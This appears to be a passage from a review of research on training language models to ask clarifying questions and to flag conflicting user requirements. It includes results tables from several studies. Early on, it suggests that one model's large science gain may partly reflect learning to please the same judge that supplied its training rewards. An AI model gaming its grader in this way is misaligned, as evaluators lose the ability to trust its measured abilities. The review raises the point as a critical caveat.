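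Zhao and colleagues also tested the models on complete questions, to see whether training had damaged their other abilities. The version trained on false claims fell from 76% to 72% in mathematics, while the version trained on missing facts rose to 78%. Both improved on a sample of HealthBench. A version that only imitated example dialogues about missing facts fell from 0.53 to 0.25 on HealthBench, although it had learned to ask more questions.

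Some of the other gains are suspiciously large. The version trained on false claims rose from 31% to 78% on a set of very hard science questions, overtaking GPT-4.1, although its training covered only mathematics and medicine. The same judge supplied the training rewards and graded this test, so the model may partly have learned to write answers that this judge accepts. Other judges agreed with this judge on 50 AskBench conversations, but that check did not cover the complete questions. The results are therefore weak evidence that this training leaves ordinary abilities intact.

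### Training with a limited number of questions

A model can also learn to get more from each question. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained an assistant that helps people describe an image they want. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details, and had a language model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, could ask a simulated user one question for each hidden detail. It then wrote a full description, and its reward was

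reward = hidden details recovered / all hidden details

The training compares 32 attempts at the same request. If the attempts recover 40% of the details on average, one that recovers 60% gets a score of +0.2, which makes the model more likely to ask the questions that attempt asked. A detail that every attempt can guess from the request gives none of them an advantage.

The training used only 290 requests. On 78 new requests, the assistant recovered 78% of the hidden details, compared with 28% before training, while asking the same number of questions. When it could not ask questions, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so the improvement came from its questions and not from better guesses.

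The assistant was much worse at deciding when to stop asking questions. When it could choose how many to ask, it usually asked too few and recovered less than it had with a fixed number. This is not surprising, because it had never made that choice in training. M R and colleagues also trained a version with simulated users who might stop answering at any point, but this version did no better with impatient users than the original.

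The researchers then had 76 people describe photographs to the trained and untrained assistants, and offered a bonus for reproducing the photographs well. The assistant kept asking questions until the person chose to stop or had been asked 15.

| Average per photograph | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words exchanged | 195 | 267 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
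| Gain in the description's similarity to the reference | 0.018 | 0.035 |

With the trained assistant, people got better descriptions in less time and from fewer questions. The gain in similarity doubled but was small on a scale where identical descriptions score 1, and the study did not measure whether people were more satisfied. Counting only the number of questions would overstate how much effort the training saved people, because the trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer and people wrote longer answers.

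Participants could look at the photograph whenever they liked, whereas someone who has forgotten a prescription may have nothing to check. The study also covered only images, so it doesn't show whether the training harmed the model's other abilities.

### Training a model to notice conflicts

None of these methods trains a model to notice that a user's own statements conflict. Wang and colleagues developed one that does, called SynUC, which turns real WildChat conversations into training examples:

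1. A language model lists the requirements still in force, including those the user has only implied.
2. It chooses one and invents a new requirement that is incompatible with it. The change concerns one of eight aspects of communication, such as the setting, the participants or the purpose, and at least one of the two requirements must be implied.
3. It writes a natural next message that conveys the new requirement without any sign that the user means to replace the old one.
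4. It checks that the two requirements conflict, then that they still conflict in the context of the whole conversation, and discards doubtful cases.

The system also keeps examples of successful and failed attempts to guide later ones. The final training set had 917 implicit conflicts, 676 explicit revisions and 894 ordinary messages. Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), first learned to imitate worked examples. It then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

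reward = label + 0.2 × format + 0.4 × pair

The model earns the "pair" part by naming the two incompatible requirements and identifying whether the user stated or implied each one. This part counts only if the label and format are also correct. If each part is worth up to 1, a model that gives the right label for the wrong reason gets 1.2 points instead of 1.6. All the training ran on a single graphics processor.

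The table shows the trained model's results on UC-Bench. The last column, inferred from the published overall scores, averages the results for ordinary messages and explicit revisions. MultiTurnInstruct is an earlier method of generating such data.

| Model | Implicit conflicts caught | Other messages labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | 13% | 76% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, MultiTurnInstruct data | 82% | 61% |
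| Qwen3.5-4B, SynUC data, imitation only | 82% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, SynUC data, full reward | 84% | 79% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 55% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 80% |

The small model caught far more conflicts than the large general ones without doing much worse on other messages. Training on either MultiTurnInstruct or SynUC's data taught the model to report conflicts, but only SynUC's data also taught it to recognise messages without one. Almost all of the improvement came from imitation. The reward for naming the conflicting pair added less than one percentage point to the share of conflicts caught. Human reviewers preferred explanations from the model trained with that reward in 24% of cases and from the model trained without it in 20%, and called the rest ties.

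Some evidence suggests that the model learned a general skill. Its training conversations all came from WildChat, yet it caught 85% of the conflicts in the benchmark's LMSYS portion and 96% in ShareGPT, compared with 77% in WildChat. It also did more than copy the model that generated its examples. When Qwen3.7 Plus generated them, the small model caught 61% of conflicts, compared with 43% for Qwen3.7 Plus itself.

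But in both the training set and the benchmark, the conflict comes from a message added to a real conversation to fit the same definition. The small model was trained on hundreds of examples of what does and doesn't count as a conflict under that definition, such as whether a late-night jazz show is compatible with a family trip. The large models saw none, which probably explains part of the small model's lead. The results show that the skill transfers between collections of chats, but not that it transfers to conflicts that users create themselves or to factual ones like the warfarin case. A fairer test would give the large models some labelled examples and use conflicts that the users had confirmed.

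The trained model also mislabelled about 21% of the messages without an implicit conflict. In some of these cases, it only confused ordinary messages with explicit revisions. But if it had flagged all of them as implicit conflicts, and 5% of messages contained a real one, then in every 1,000 messages it would catch 42 of the 50 real conflicts and raise about 200 false alarms.

### Using a separate checker

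The SynUC model labels messages but does not write replies, so a developer could use it to check messages before another model answers. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) describes a similar coding assistant. A classifier first labels each request as clear or unclear, and the assistant writes code for clear requests and asks a question about unclear ones.

Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, tested a checker that works throughout a long task. They used incomplete versions of software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. One agent edited the code while another watched for missing information and decided when to ask the user. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this system completed 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026) gives further results from a revised version of the study:

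| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete instructions, no questions | 54.8% | not given |
| Single agent that can ask | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| Separate agent decides when to ask | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Full instructions | 70.4% | 72.8% |

For Claude, the separate agent recovered 94% of the performance lost to incomplete instructions, and the single agent recovered 41%. Timing may explain part of the difference. The single agent asked 44% of its questions late in the task, when answers help less, while the two-agent system asked 85% in the early and middle stages.

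Claude's checker also tended to ask questions in the tasks where they helped. It asked in 69% of tasks, and Claude solved 66% of those, compared with the roughly 44% it would have solved without questions. In the remaining tasks, Claude did about as well as it would have without the checker. Kimi's checker asked in 87% of tasks and asked roughly four times as many questions overall, but the system solved the same share of tasks. The same design can therefore lead to very different amounts of questioning, depending on the model.

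All the tasks in that experiment had incomplete instructions, so it could not measure how often the system asks needless questions about complete ones. Fang and colleagues included complete tasks when they tested the same approach on shorter programming problems, and the results were less favourable. With GPT-5.5, adding the second agent meant that the system asked 20% of the needed questions, up from 15%, but the share of its questions that were needed fell from 59% to 34%. For every 100 needed questions, the system asked roughly 34 more questions in total but only five more needed ones. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because Fang and colleagues compared each question with a list of needed ones, and a question not on the list might still help an agent finish a task.

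A checker can reduce unnecessary questions by testing each one before the user sees it, as CONTRA does. CONTRA checks whether the instructions already contain the answer. Without this check, the share of GPT-5-mini's questions that were needed fell from 36% to 26%. But writing and running programs to test each question takes a lot of computation.

Training takes substantial resources at the start but need not increase the computation for each reply. The image assistant used about half as many tokens per conversation after training, mostly because it reasoned less before each question. But a developer must be able to retrain the model, check that it hasn't lost other abilities, and train it again if it asks too many questions. A checker leaves the main model unchanged, so it also works with models the developer cannot retrain. If it raises too many false alarms, the developer can adjust it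 or switch it off. However, it adds delay and computation to every message it checks, including the many that need no question.
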